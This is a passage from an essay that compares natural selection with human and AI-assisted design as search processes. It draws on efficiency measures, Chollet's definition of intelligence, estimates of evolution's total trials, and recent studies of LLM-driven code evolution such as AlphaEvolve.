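Dividing by resources isn't the only way to combine results and costs. Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, compare the cost of a search with what blind search would have cost on the same problem. Robert Chis-Ciure studies consciousness at the University of Sussex, and Michael Levin is a biologist at Tufts University who works on how cells build and repair bodies. Their measure is

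K = log₁₀(expected cost of blind search / expected cost of the actual search).

Here K measures search efficiency, not Kolmogorov complexity, for which Legg and Hutter use the same letter. A searcher that does no better than chance scores 0, however long it runs. One that uses a tenth of the resources random search would need scores 1, and one that uses a thousandth scores 3.

Before calculating K, one has to specify the problem. Chis-Ciure and Levin do this with five items: the possible states, the moves between them, the moves that are physically impossible, a way of evaluating states, and how far ahead the searcher can look. Each move has a cost, in joules, seconds or some other unit. The blind searcher must face the same problem as the real one, with the same moves at the same costs.

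Their simpler example is *Dictyostelium*, a soil amoeba that crawls 100 micrometers, about ten times its own length, toward a chemical signal. The time a cell would need to cover that distance by wandering at random is roughly the distance squared divided by the cell's rate of spread. At 30 to 40 square micrometers per minute, that is 15,000 to 20,000 seconds. The real amoeba takes about 100 seconds, which makes it 150 to 200 times faster and gives a K of about 2.2. A different standard formula for random walks would halve the estimated time for random wandering but lower K by only 0.3.

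The other example is a flatworm, *Dugesia japonica*, in water containing barium chloride. The barium destroys the heads of about 83 percent of the worms within three days. These worms then grow complete new heads that tolerate it by day 37. About 2,700 of the worm's gene transcripts differ in activity between the new heads and normal ones. Chis-Ciure and Levin suppose that tolerance requires changing just ten of these. There are about 5.6 × 10²⁷ ways to choose ten out of 2,700. If the worm's 100,000 or so stem cells each tried a new combination every 30 hours, they would need about 6 × 10²⁷ seconds to try them all. The worm needed 3.2 million seconds, which gives a K of about 21.

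This figure depends heavily on the assumption that the blind searcher has to get all ten genes right at once and learns nothing from getting nine. Suppose instead that each change helped a little by itself and that cells could keep it. The 100,000 stem cells could then test all 2,700 genes, one gene per cell, in a single cycle of 30 hours. The worm would be slower than that searcher, and K would be about −1.5. Chis-Ciure and Levin warn that K is "only as good as the null model," meaning the blind search chosen for comparison. They call theirs conservative because it starts with the right 2,700 transcripts already picked out. It is conservative in that respect, but the experiment doesn't show that the worm had to get all ten genes right at once.

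Both scores also apply to organisms, which are products of evolution. To score evolution itself, we have to treat a breeding population as the searcher and count whatever that population used in its search.

### Where the two measures disagree

Suppose that the cost is the number of trials, and that a result is worth b bits. Blind search needs about 2ᵇ trials to match it. A searcher that needs n trials therefore scores

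b / n

on Yudkowsky's original measure, and

K = log₁₀(2ᵇ / n), or about 0.3b − log₁₀ n,

on the logarithmic one. If K is converted to bits, it becomes b − log₂ n, which is close to the active information that Dembski and Marks calculate for a search that is certain to succeed.

When two searchers reach equally good results, both formulas favor the one that used fewer trials, but they can disagree when the results differ. Suppose one designer finds a 10-bit solution on her first trial, and another finds a 100-bit solution after 1,000 trials. The first gets 10 bits per trial and the second only 0.1, so the first looks a hundred times more intelligent. But blind search would have needed about 1,000 trials to match the first designer and 10³⁰ to match the second, so the second looks more intelligent when measured by orders of magnitude saved, about 27 against 3.

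Yudkowsky's own example in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* supports using the logarithm. One mind gets 40 bits from a trillion computer operations, and another gets 80 bits from two trillion. Both get 40 bits per trillion operations, but Yudkowsky suspected the second was probably better designed. A blind searcher that tested one design per operation would need about 1.1 trillion operations to reach 40 bits, so the first mind is hardly better than chance and has a K of 0.04. The second mind has a K of 11.8.

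The logarithm has its own weakness, since it gives higher scores to larger problems. A designer who solves a hundred separate 10-bit problems, each on the first trial, gets 10 bits per trial however the problems are grouped. K is 3 for each problem alone, but about 299 if the hundred are treated as one problem that blind search must solve all at once. Chis-Ciure and Levin consider it an advantage that K can add up over independent stages. But it also means that evolution scores far higher when a whole animal is treated as one problem than when each adaptation is treated separately.

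Richard Dawkins's "weasel" program allows a comparison of the two measures. It searches for METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL, one of 27²⁸ (about 1.2 × 10⁴⁰) possible strings, so finding the phrase is worth 133 bits. The program starts with a random string and copies it many times with occasional errors. It then keeps the copy that most resembles the phrase and repeats the process with that one. In Dawkins's three runs it reached the phrase after 43, 64 and 41 generations. He didn't say how many copies each generation had, but with 100, the first run would have taken 4,300 trials.

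Other versions of the search keep each letter as soon as it is right. Arthur distinguishes two cases, using the task of turning HEAD into TAIL one letter at a time. If any string of letters is allowed along the way, the task is easy. If every step has to be an English word, the route is longer (HEAD, HEAL, TEAL, TELL, TALL, TAIL), and for some pairs of words there is no route at all. In his worst solvable case, the letters have to be found in one fixed order. A phrase of L letters from an alphabet of A symbols then takes an average of LA − (L − 1) trials, which is 729 for the weasel phrase. When the letters can be found in any order, Wilf and Ewens (2010), in *There's plenty of time for evolution*, give the average as

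(ln L + 0.577) / ln(A / (A − 1)) + ½,

or about 104 trials. Living things probably fall between these two cases, since some mutations help only after others have spread.

| Searcher | Trials | Bits per trial | K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind typist | 1.2 × 10⁴⁰ | 10⁻³⁸ | 0 |
| Dawkins's program, with 100 copies per generation | 4,300 | 0.03 | 36.4 |
| Correct letters kept, fixed order | 729 | 0.18 | 37.2 |
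| Correct letters kept, any order | 104 | 1.3 | 38.1 |
| Someone who already knows the phrase | 1 | 133 | 40.1 |

Measured in bits per trial, the person who knows the phrase beats Dawkins's program by a factor of 4,300, and the program looks nearly as hopeless as the blind typist. Measured by K, the program gets about nine tenths of the highest possible score. People who compare evolution with chance, as Dawkins did, will be impressed that the program needs 36 orders of magnitude fewer trials than chance, while people who compare it with an engineer will notice the thousands of wasted copies in the same run.

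Unlike evolution, the program selects copies by their resemblance to a distant target, and Dawkins himself called it misleading in this respect. But it does show how much shorter a search can be when it keeps partial successes. Arthur illustrates this with a combination lock that has 23 letter wheels, one for each letter of the phrase without its spaces. At one guess per second, blind search would take about 10²⁵ years, while a search that kept correct letters would take ten minutes at most.

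### How many trials has evolution made?

To apply either measure to the whole history of life, we need to know roughly how many trials there have been. In *How much life has ever existed on Earth?*, the earth scientist Peter Crockford and his colleagues estimate that between 10³⁹ and 10⁴⁰ cells have ever lived, compared with about 10³⁰ alive today. They began with the carbon that plants and microbes take up to build their bodies, using oxygen isotopes in ancient salt deposits as clues to past uptake. The total since life began is about 100 quintillion (10²⁰) tons, roughly a hundred times all the carbon in the Earth. They then converted this carbon into a number of cells using the present ratio between carbon uptake and living cells.

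If each cell counts as one experiment, Yudkowsky's figure of 10⁴⁴ would therefore be at least ten thousand times too high. The number of different designs may be lower than even 10⁴⁰, because an exact copy of a parent cell is not a new design. But each cell contains thousands of genes, and a new version of any of them could count as a trial.

In *How much of protein sequence space has been explored by life on Earth?*, Dryden, Thomson and White (2008) counted proteins instead of cells. For an upper limit, they multiplied 10³⁰ bacteria by 10⁴ genes each and assumed that every gene turned into a completely new one every year for 4 billion years. That gives 4 × 10⁴³ protein sequences, far more than could have occurred. For a lower limit, they assumed a billion bacterial species with a thousand unique sequences each and got 4 × 10²¹. They describe this as one changed sequence per species per year,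 but that would give only 4 × 10¹⁸, so the published figure seems to treat all thousand sequences as new each year. Either way, the limits are more than twenty orders of magnitude apart.

The estimate was part of an argument that life may have tried practically every useful kind of protein. A chain of 100 amino acids, chosen from the usual 20, has about 10¹³⁰ possible sequences. Dryden and colleagues consider this number irrelevant, because many proteins work just as well after most of their amino acids are swapped for similar ones, and some working parts of proteins are much shorter. There are only about 10⁴³ chains of 33 amino acids, so at the estimate's upper limit life could have tried them all. *Percolation in protein sequence space* draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same upper limit, because 10⁴³ is a minuscule fraction of the roughly 10⁴⁰⁰ possible sequences for a medium-sized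 protein.

This disagreement has a large effect on evolution's score. Suppose evolution made 4 × 10⁴³ trials in search of one particular sequence. If there were only 10⁴³ sequences to choose from, K is slightly below zero, which means evolution did no better than chance. If there were 10¹³⁰, K is about 86. The cost is the same in both cases, so the whole difference comes from the estimated size of the search space. Evolution also looks least intelligent if it explored the space most thoroughly, which is a little odd, but exhaustive search always scores poorly on a measure of efficiency.

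For whole organisms the search space is certainly too large to exhaust. By Häggström's rough estimate, a large animal or plant represents at least 3,300 bits. If we count all 10⁴⁰ cells against this one result, evolution gets about 3 × 10⁻³⁷ bits per cell, which is close enough to zero to fit Yudkowsky's view. Its K is at least 960. An engineer who produced something equally improbable with 1,000 prototypes would get at least 3.3 bits per prototype and a K of at least 997. The engineer ranks higher on both measures, by a factor of 10³⁷ in bits per cell or prototype and by about 4 percent in K.

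### Time, trials, successive steps and energy

Many of evolution's trials happen at the same time. Dividing Crockford's total by the number of cells alive today gives between 1 and 10 billion replacements of the whole living population. The real number may be higher, since there were probably fewer cells in the past. Still, a search with 10⁴⁰ trials may have had only around 10¹⁰ successive steps.

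Wilf and Ewens show how much difference this makes. They imagine a population with a million births a year that needs an improvement in each of 20,000 genes. They estimate that each gene acquires about 250 new mutations a year across the population, and guess that one mutation in 10,000 is an improvement. Each gene then has about a 1 in 40 chance of being improved each year. Blind search for all 20,000 improvements at once would take about 10³²⁰⁴¹ years (the paper prints 10³⁴⁰⁴⁰, apparently a slip). If the population keeps each improvement as it arises, the search takes only about 400 years on average. That is roughly 270 bits per year, but less than a thousandth of a bit per birth. The model leaves out the generations each improvement needs to spread, so the real time would be longer.

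Elapsed time is easy to measure but depends on the equipment. Dawkins's first weasel program took half an hour. When he rewrote it in a faster programming language, it took 11 seconds, though the search was no cleverer. Bacteria have a similar advantage over mice, since some divide every half hour.

Counting trials favors engineers, because a calculation that rules out a thousand designs counts as no trials at all. The calculation does use energy, though, and the carbon figures give a rough idea of how much energy evolution uses. Dividing 10²⁰ tons of carbon by 10³⁹ cells gives 10⁻¹³ grams per cell. Sugar contains about 40 kilojoules per gram of carbon, so an average cell uses about 4 billionths of a joule. A person sitting still uses about 100 joules per second.

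In Ayala's example, bacteria face three antibiotics one after another. Each round takes about 22 doublings, which turn one cell into about 4 million. The whole search therefore takes 66 generations, or 33 hours at two divisions per hour, and about 25 million cells. A blind search would need about 10¹⁸ cells, so K is 10.6.

Suppose a chemist engineers the same resistance from scratch in a year by testing 1,000 altered bacteria in 20 successive batches. These figures are invented, but all except the number of batches could be wrong by a factor of a hundred without changing the ranking.

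| Unit | Bacteria | Chemist | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 33 hours | 1 year | Bacteria |
| Trials | 25 million cells | 1,000 altered bacteria | Chemist |
| Successive steps | 66 generations | 20 batches | Chemist |
| Energy | 0.1 joules | 3.7 billion joules of food | Bacteria |

The energy comparison favors the chemist because it omits her laboratory's electricity. Evolution would do much worse with larger animals. A mouse eats about 50 kilojoules a day, so a population of 10,000 mice that took 1,000 years to evolve a new trait would eat enough to feed an engineer for 50,000 years. If an engineer could design an equivalent trait within her career, she would use less time, fewer trials and less energy, and probably fewer successive steps too.

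It is less clear whether the mice's food is a cost of the search. A reader of *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* suggested that something is a resource only if using it for one goal makes it unavailable for another. A laboratory's budget meets this condition, because the money could have paid for other research. The mice would have eaten the same food even if no useful mutation had appeared, and natural selection could not have used it for anything else. By that definition evolution's search used almost no resources, but it would be strange to call it efficient for this reason.

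How much work the chemist has to do also depends on where she starts. If she could copy known resistance genes from a database, she might finish within a week, because other researchers, and other bacteria before them, had already done most of the search.

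## Who gets credit for the knowledge a designer inherits?

A reader of *Optimization* noticed that people depend on their starting point as much as the chemist does. He wrote that he might be able to build a motor vehicle with a workshop, the internet and a junkyard, but that on a desert island he could probably make a litter at best, or perhaps a wooden bicycle. Judging him by his results would make him seem much less intelligent on the island, even though only his starting point had changed.

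Yudkowsky replied that this was partly why he wrote about "optimization processes" instead of optimizers. Building a nuclear power plant takes an economy and a history of science as well as a crew of engineers, even if much of the effort comes at the end. The reader then asked how anyone could standardize such comparisons, for example to tell whether building a wagon in 1850 took better or more optimization than building a car in 1950. The car is the better vehicle, but its builders could buy steel, tires and gasoline. Evolution raises the same problem, because every population starts with genes that earlier selection has tested.

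### Chollet's measure

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the artificial intelligence researcher François Chollet argues that skill alone is no sign of intelligence, because it can come from built-in knowledge or from practice. If an engineer solves an IQ-test question and writes the solution as a program, the program will answer correctly, but the intelligence was the engineer's. OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota 2, got its skill from practice. It trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players, but once the public could play against it, people who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it within days.

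Chollet therefore defines intelligence as "the rate at which a learner turns its experience and priors into new skills," where priors are what the learner knows at the start. The skills have to be valuable ones that involve some uncertainty. Schematically, each task contributes

skill × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience),

and the learner's intelligence is the average over a chosen set of tasks, weighted by how much we value each one.

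To measure these quantities, Chollet uses H(S), the length in bits of the shortest program S that performs the task well enough. This is Kolmogorov complexity again. H(S | A) is the length that remains for someone who can already use A, the learner's starting state. Then

priors = (H(S) − H(S | A)) / H(S),

which is the share of the solution that the learner had from the beginning. Experience is the relevant new information that practice offers, as a share of the same total, and a slow learner who has to see the same thing twice pays for it twice. Generalization difficulty is the share still missing for someone who has both the starting state and the simplest program that would have done perfectly in practice.

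Suppose two opticians grind equally good underwater lenses, and the shortest solution is 1,000 bits long. The first has a degree in optics, which supplies 800 of the bits. She gets another 100 from practice and works out the last 100 herself, so her score is 0.1 / (0.8 + 0.1), or about 0.11. The second taught himself. He started with 200 bits, got 400 from practice and worked out 400, so his score is 0.4 / (0.2 + 0.4), or about 0.67, six times hers. Her education lowers her score by making the denominator larger and the numerator smaller.

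Someone who needs a lens would still hire the woman with the degree. Chollet would agree, because he treats skill as a product of intelligence, not intelligence itself. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficiency in acquiring skills, but accepts that this efficiency is one manifestation of it.

For evolution, the learner is the breeding population. Its priors are in its genomes, its experience consists of births and deaths under selection, and the organisms correspond to the programs that the learner writes. A population of pocket mice on lava scores almost zero. It started with everything a mouse needs except the right version of one gene, and owls test the dark mice for exactly the same thing as they tested the mice's ancestors. An engineer would also score nothing on a task like that, because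 it has no generalization difficulty. To score well, evolution has to produce organisms that cope with conditions their ancestors never met, which it sometimes does. Chollet points out that human bodies evolved for running on the savanna but can also swim across lakes and climb Mount Everest.

Chollet thinks a fair comparison requires two learners that can do the same tasks, can reach a fixed level of skill, and start with similar knowledge. The more intelligent one is the one that needs less experience to reach that level. The formula allows for different priors, but he considers it impractical to measure them fully and recommends matching them instead. Matching is feasible for a person and a computer program but much harder for a fish population and an instrument maker, because nobody knows how much schooling in optics equals a working ancestral eye.

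Chollet also exempts innate strategies for learning, such as the assumption that events have causes, because they are part of the intelligence he wants to measure. An engineer's score is therefore not lowered for the most valuable thing evolution gave her. The same rule would have to exempt anything in a genome that makes later evolution easier.

He doesn't rank evolution himself. He remarks that its abilities match widely accepted definitions of intelligence, and that people don't call it intelligent because it isn't enough like a human. His measure doesn't try to correct this, since he thinks a scale centered on human tasks is necessary.

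### Three ways to charge for an inheritance

Even without measuring anyone's priors exactly, a comparison needs some rule for dealing with them. There are three obvious conventions:

1. Charge neither side. Both face the whole problem, and each pays only for its own trials.
2. Charge both sides. Each also pays for all the earlier searching that produced what it started with.
3. Charge only for the last step. Each faces only the part of the problem that its inheritance left unsolved, and pays only for its own trials.

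Take again the bacteria that meet three antibiotics one after another. They need about 25 million cells to find a combination that would cost blind search 10¹⁸, so their search efficiency, K, is 10.6. Their competitor is a chemist with a database of 1,000 resistance genes. Ten of the genes work against each drug, but the database doesn't show which. She picks one gene for each drug, puts all three into a bacterium, and succeeds on her tenth attempt. (The figures for the chemist are invented.)

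If we don't count the search that produced what each side inherited, the chemist has solved a problem of size 10¹⁸ in ten trials. Her K is 17, much higher than evolution's.

If we count the work behind inherited knowledge for both sides, the bacteria's total includes their ancestors. Crockford and his colleagues' estimate implies that this could be as many as 10⁴⁰ cells, if we include all earlier life. The chemist's total includes the same cells, because she started with a living bacterium and copied genes that other bacteria had evolved. It also includes centuries of human research. That research and the 25 million cells in the bacteria's own search are both negligible next to 10⁴⁰ cells, so the result is a tie.

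If we credit each side only for its last step, the bacteria's K stays at 10.6, because the one-in-a-million chance of resistance to each drug already takes their existing genes into account. The chemist's problem becomes smaller, since a random choice of three genes from her database would work once in (1,000/10)³, or a million, attempts. She needed ten, so her K is 5, lower than the bacteria's.

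| Convention | Bacteria | Chemist | Higher rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge neither | K = 10.6 | K = 17 | Chemist |
| Charge both | Up to 10⁴⁰ cells | The same cells, plus human research | Tie |
| Charge only for the last step | K = 10.6 | K = 5 | Bacteria |

The last-step result depends on what is in the database. If the database listed the right drug next to each gene, anyone who picked from the right list would succeed at once, and the chemist's K would be zero.

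Counting what both sides inherited has a different weakness: there is no natural place to stop. The reader who asked about the wagon also imagined two identical computers buried on the moon, only one of which has enough energy nearby to get itself out. He wondered whether the energy was part of the system, and how much of the universe he had to include before the system's power had a unique value. The count for the chemist could likewise include her brain, the sun that grew her food, and so on. This convention suits someone who wants to know what it takes to get a resistant bacterium from a lifeless planet, but we learn almost nothing about the chemist from it.

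If we ignore what the builders inherited, the car of 1950 ranks above the wagon of 1850. If we count all the work behind each vehicle, the car required more, because its builders inherited the wheel from the wagon and another century of engineering. If we count only the last step, both are rather ordinary, since wheelwrights had been making wagons for thousands of years by 1850 and factories had been making cars for decades by 1950. Somebody who built a car in 1850 would outrank both. Counting only the last step seems closest to what people mean when they praise a designer, although it requires knowing what the designer had to start with.

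### Is human design also trial and error?

The psychologist Donald Campbell thought that once an engineer has used all the knowledge she inherited, she can only guess how to go further. "In going beyond what is already known, one cannot but go blindly," he wrote in 1974. He called his theory blind variation and selective retention: scientists and engineers produce ideas without knowing which will succeed, and keep those that pass a test.

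Campbell did not mean that people try things at random. Tim Tyler's essay *Evolution Sees!* quotes Gary Cziko, who wrote *Without Miracles*, defending the idea. Cziko describes a scientist looking for a new superconductor. Theory and earlier experiments tell her which substances are promising, but she cannot know whether a new mixture will be better until she tests it. Cziko compares her to someone groping for a light switch in a dark room. Touching the right wall reduces the search from three dimensions to two, and finding the molding along which the switch sits reduces it to one. If the room is a hundred hand-widths long in each direction, a million possible places become ten thousand and then a hundred, which the person still has to search by touch.

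Tyler calls this an abuse of the word. Blindness ordinarily means seeing nothing, but Campbell and Cziko use it to mean failing to see at least one thing. By that definition, astronomers would be blind because they cannot see the far side of the moon. He prefers to call scientists "not omniscient."

He is right about the word, but the looser sense hides the difference that matters here. Almost by definition, nobody knows in advance what they have yet to find out, but knowledge narrows the guesses more in some cases than in others. In Cziko's room it rules out all but one place in ten thousand. Natural selection has nothing comparable, since a mouse on lava is no more likely to get a mutation for dark fur because dark fur would help. But Campbell's point does count against the idea that engineers simply calculate the answer. Where their knowledge runs out, they use trial and error, much as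 a population evolves.

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich and his co-authors argue that bows, kayaks and similar traditional tools came from people who copied earlier versions and kept small improvements, often without knowing why they helped. This process is cumulative selection acting on designs instead of genes. In their view, a good bow has to balance so many properties that probably no individual could have worked out the best design. Others argue that humans have such tools because they are unusually good at reasoning about causes.

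An experiment in Lille, France, compared these explanations on a small scale. Students tried to make a wheel roll as fast as possible down a sloping track about a meter long. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that could sit in any of 12 positions, which allowed 20,736 arrangements. Its speed depended on how close the weights were to the axle and where the wheel's center of mass was at the start. The researchers put 70 of the students into 14 chains of five. Each student had five attempts, and the next student in the chain could see the last two arrangements and their speeds. Afterward, each student predicted which wheel in each of ten pairs would be faster, or whether the two would tie.

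The average speed rose from 123.6 meters per hour at the end of the first student's turn to 145.7 at the end of the fifth's. The highest possible speed was about 154, so the later students closed roughly 70 percent of the gap between the first students' average and the maximum. The students' understanding did not improve. The first students scored 4.6 out of 10 on the predictions and the fifth scored 4.5, while guessing would give about 3.3.

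Another 70 students could also write down a theory of the wheel, in up to 340 characters, for the next person. Their wheels improved at about the same rate. Of the 56 students who received a theory, only six got one that mentioned both causes of speed. Another 15 read only about the distance from the axle, 17 only about the center of mass, and 18 received something irrelevant. Students who read about only one cause understood that cause better and the other worse, and they tried a narrower range of wheels.

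Although the students couldn't pass the test, useful intuitions guided their search. They tended to put the center of mass either in the middle or toward the upper right, where it gives the wheel a better start. The experiment had no group in which one person made all 25 attempts, or in which a computer picked wheels at random, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from copying and how much from having more tries. It does show that a series of people can improve a device considerably while their understanding of it stays the same. A bow has many more than two relevant properties, which makes Henrich's explanation more plausible for bows than for this wheel. His explanation probably applies less well to a telescope, whose makers could calculate the paths of light.

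The chains also illustrate the three conventions, because every attempt was recorded. If we count only the fifth student's own attempts, it took five to make a wheel that runs at 145.7 meters per hour. If we also count the earlier students' attempts, it took 25. If we credit the fifth student only with the last improvement, that student added about 5 meters per hour, the average gain from one student to the next.

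### What animals learn and cannot pass on

Animals also learn a great deal during their lives, but their descendants inherit little of it. In most species, each generation performs billions of steps of learning and then dies, leaving only a slight change in the mix of genes. Humans pass some of their learning on through culture, so the next generation can start from there. Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, treats this difference as the main reason human abilities grew so suddenly. He denies that human history is evidence for a "sharp left turn", a predicted jump in the abilities of AI systems.

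Pope roughly estimates how much faster culture advances than natural selection. If a brain makes two updates per second and a generation lasts 20 years, one person's brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in that time. If only one part in 10,000 of what people learn becomes a permanent part of culture, that leaves about 120,000 updates for each generation of natural selection, so culture would advance roughly 100,000 times faster.

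The estimate treats one brain update as equal to one generation of selection, but there is no strong reason to do so. Selection can change the frequencies of thousands of genes at once. If each of 20,000 genes counted as a separate update, the ratio would fall to six. But a brain update can also alter many connections at once, and Pope counts only one person's brain. The figure is best taken as an illustration, but his explanation doesn't depend on it. The century between the wagon and the car was only five generations by his count, and few animal populations change that much in five generations.

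If Pope is right, human designers are fast mainly because they can keep what their predecessors learned, and less because each of them is a better searcher. If an engineer were raised without any culture, nearly everything she learned would be lost when she died, as happens with a fox. Chollet's measure would give her more credit than her colleagues for the same design, since she would have to work out much more of it herself.

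### AlphaEvolve and its successors

Some recent computer systems combine inherited knowledge with selection and let researchers vary the two separately. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) describe one such system, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve. A person specifies a problem and supplies a program that scores solutions. AlphaEvolve keeps a population of candidate programs, picks some of the better ones, and shows them to a language model. The model writes altered versions, the scoring program rates them, and the cycle repeats. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes this as a loop that "mimics natural selection." The selection does resemble nature's, but the mutations come from a model that has learned from a vast amount of human text and code.

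The combination works. According to Google Cloud, AlphaEvolve found a better way to schedule tasks in Google's data centers, which frees an average of 0.7 percent of the company's worldwide computing resources. It also made an important piece of the code behind Google's Gemini models run 23 percent faster, which shortened Gemini's training time by 1 percent.

Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, tested how much of this success comes from the evolutionary loop by largely removing it. They asked a language model for many separate programs, without showing it any earlier attempts, and kept the best one. With a budget of $20 per problem, this matched or beat ShinkaEvolve, an elaborate evolutionary system, on four of nine mathematical problems. In a second method, they showed the model randomly chosen earlier programs that had run without errors,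 regardless of their scores. This matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six of the nine.

The first method resembles blind search because it doesn't use the results of earlier trials. It still succeeds because its guesses come from a model full of inherited knowledge, whereas random typing would hardly ever produce a program that runs. The exception was the kissing problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one, here in 11 dimensions. AlphaEvolve reached 593 spheres, while the two simple methods reached 438 and ShinkaEvolve 402. Gideoni and his co-authors think solutions to this problem have to build on earlier ones. But AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert help, so selection may not explain the whole difference.

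Human knowledge also entered through the instructions. With a prompt full of expert hints about packing circles into a square, ShinkaEvolve reached the best known result in all three runs. With minimal hints, it did so in one of three. These are very few runs, but another test also suggests that human input mattered. On a problem called the uncertainty inequality, where lower numbers are better, all the methods improved the known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When the researchers restated the problem so that the programs could search a larger class of functions, all of them reached 0.3482, so restating the problem gained about twenty times as much as the search had.

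In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) recorded 121 runs of four evolutionary coding agents. They found that about 30 percent of the lines of code added in a typical run were exact copies of lines that the same lineage had deleted earlier. They also took programs from the middle of mathematical runs and tuned the numbers in them, using 24 tests each. In 13 of 15 cases, this matched or beat the best result of the whole run. When they repeated the prompts that had led to 36 breakthroughs, the model almost never wrote the same program again, but the new programs typically achieved about three quarters of the original score. This suggests that many breakthroughs depended less on one lucky mutation than on what the model could already do with the material in its prompt.

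Adding an outside software library, and with it more inherited knowledge, helped more often than any other kind of change. This finding is a little shaky because the automatic labels for this category agreed poorly with human ones.

Some newer systems simplify the search, while others give the model more of the engineer's job. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) reports ten new records for $28, using a single script that keeps only the best candidate so far and prompts the model to improve it. *AgentDiscover* (2026) objects that AlphaEvolve's model only makes proposals inside a human-designed search loop, and lets its agents direct the search. *AgenticEvolve* (2026) keeps a population of candidates but has an agent run its own experiments before submitting one.

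How much credit the loop deserves depends on whether we count the language model as part of the inheritance or as the designer. If the model is inherited, the step the loop adds is often small, and a bit of tuning could replace much of it. If the model is the designer, it deserves credit for most of the achievement, although it learned nearly everything from people. We face the same choice with engineers, because the brains they were born with can also be counted as inheritance or as part of the designer.

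### Does evolution earn credit for human inventions?

In *Evolution Sees!*, Tyler comes close to the view that evolution deserves credit for whatever humans make, since it made their brains. He accepts that evolution was blind at first. But he argues that animals brought prediction into selection when they used their brains to choose mates, and that engineers later brought foresight into variation. He concludes that evolution can now see, and that people who still call it blind have misunderstood it.

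He is right that animals' choices affect which genes survive, so a comparison should include intelligent mate choice as part of natural history. His argument is weaker when he extends it to engineering. A telescope spreads because other people copy it, including people with no children, and not because its maker has more children. Henrich and Campbell also call this evolution, but it is a different process from natural selection.

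Yudkowsky's comments on *Optimization* suggest a better way to divide the credit. He wrote that we should compare Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, with Deep Blue, the computer that beat him, and not with its programmers. We should compare the programmers, perhaps together with the economy that built their hardware, with natural selection. Makers don't automatically earn credit for whatever their creations achieve. Deep Blue's programmers, for example, built a machine that played chess far better than they did, but they were not better players than Kasparov.

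In the same way, evolution deserves full credit for the brain, which no engineer has had to invent, but not for the telescope. By Chollet's definition, the brain is itself intelligent because it learns to do things that selection never tested, such as algebra and playing the piano. A program that only repeats a solution its engineer wrote down doesn't learn, so Chollet credits all the intelligence to the engineer. His rule about programs therefore doesn't imply that evolution has all the intelligence and the brain has none.

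Evolution could not have stored the design of a telescope in human genes. Chollet describes evolution as an "extremely low-bandwidth" channel, which can record only those features of the world that affect survival and stay the same for a very long time. It gave people a sense of objects, small numbers and space, much of which they share with other primates. The law of refraction and the knowledge needed to build a car had to come from outside the genes. Human genes hardly changed between 1850 and 1950, and wagon builders had the same kind of brain as the people who later built cars.

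## Must a designer understand what it is making?

An instrument maker who designs an underwater lens pictures how it will bend light before she grinds it. She wants it to focus, she can explain its shape, and if she uses the wrong refractive index for water, she has made a mistake. Comparing results, resources used and starting points leaves all of this out. Some people think this is what "intelligence" means, so a process could make the best lens, using few resources and starting from nothing, and still not be intelligent in their view.

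### The argument against calling evolution intelligent

People who hold this view rarely spell it out, but the argument goes roughly like this:

1. A designer is intelligent only if it has at least one of four things: foresight, a goal that it represents, reasons of its own, or the ability to be wrong about something.
2. Natural selection has no foresight, because it depends only on how variants reproduce under present conditions.
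3. Natural selection represents no goal.
4. Natural selection has no reasons of its own, because mutations don't occur in order to help.
5. Natural selection cannot be wrong, because it has no beliefs or other representations that could be false.
6. Therefore, natural selection is not an intelligent designer.

The conclusion follows, so anyone who rejects it has to reject a premise.

Few biologists would dispute that evolution lacks foresight. *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* (1992), an early statement of evolutionary psychology by John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, compares selection to an "invisible and nonforesightful engineer" that adds each part because it works under the conditions of the time. The parts may work badly when conditions change. In *Toward Mapping the Evolved Functional Organization of Mind and Brain*, Tooby and Cosmides (2000) give the example of a baby who cries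 when her parents leave her to sleep alone in the dark. A baby in the suburbs is in no danger from hyenas, but crying kept babies alive in the places where humans evolved.

The premise about goals is also hard to deny. Engineers build machines for many purposes, whereas selection builds organisms that serve only one end, the spread of their own inherited features. *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* points out that a benevolent designer could have given wild horses saddle-shaped humps and luggage racks. Neither populations nor organisms represent even that one end, since fitness is a quantity that biologists calculate. Organisms have goals such as staying warm or protecting an infant, and Tooby and Cosmides doubt that any computational system could have "maximize your fitness" as a goal. They therefore think it is a mistake to ask how Susan increases her fitness by salting her eggs,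 and better to ask what taste for salt she inherited and how it suited her ancestors' need for salt.

Having a represented goal lets a designer change course quickly. If a client changes his mind, an engineer can stop work that afternoon and start on something else, whereas a population changes course only after a new pattern of births and deaths has changed its genes.

### Competence without comprehension

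Dennett accepts most of these facts but thinks they matter less than people suppose. He says evolution has "competence without comprehension." Wasserman describes Dennett's comparison of Antoni Gaudí's basilica in Barcelona, the *Sagrada Familia*, with a termite castle that looks uncannily like it. Gaudí planned the church in advance, whereas no termite has a plan of the castle. Dennett sees evolution as working like the termites, and in The Believer's *An Interview with Daniel Dennett*, he calls it a "blind, purposeless exploration" but a very good one.

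Dennett reserves the phrase "truly intelligent designers" for people, who owe their forethought and planning to language and culture. Wasserman objects that this brings back the farsighted human designer whose role he wants to reduce. But Dennett also says that the brain resembles a termite colony. Gaudí understood his church although none of his neurons did, so a system can understand something that none of its parts understand. The fact that no gene understands eyes therefore doesn't show that a population can't. Still, Gaudí could explain his design, answer questions about it and change it on paper, and nobody has found a population doing anything comparable.

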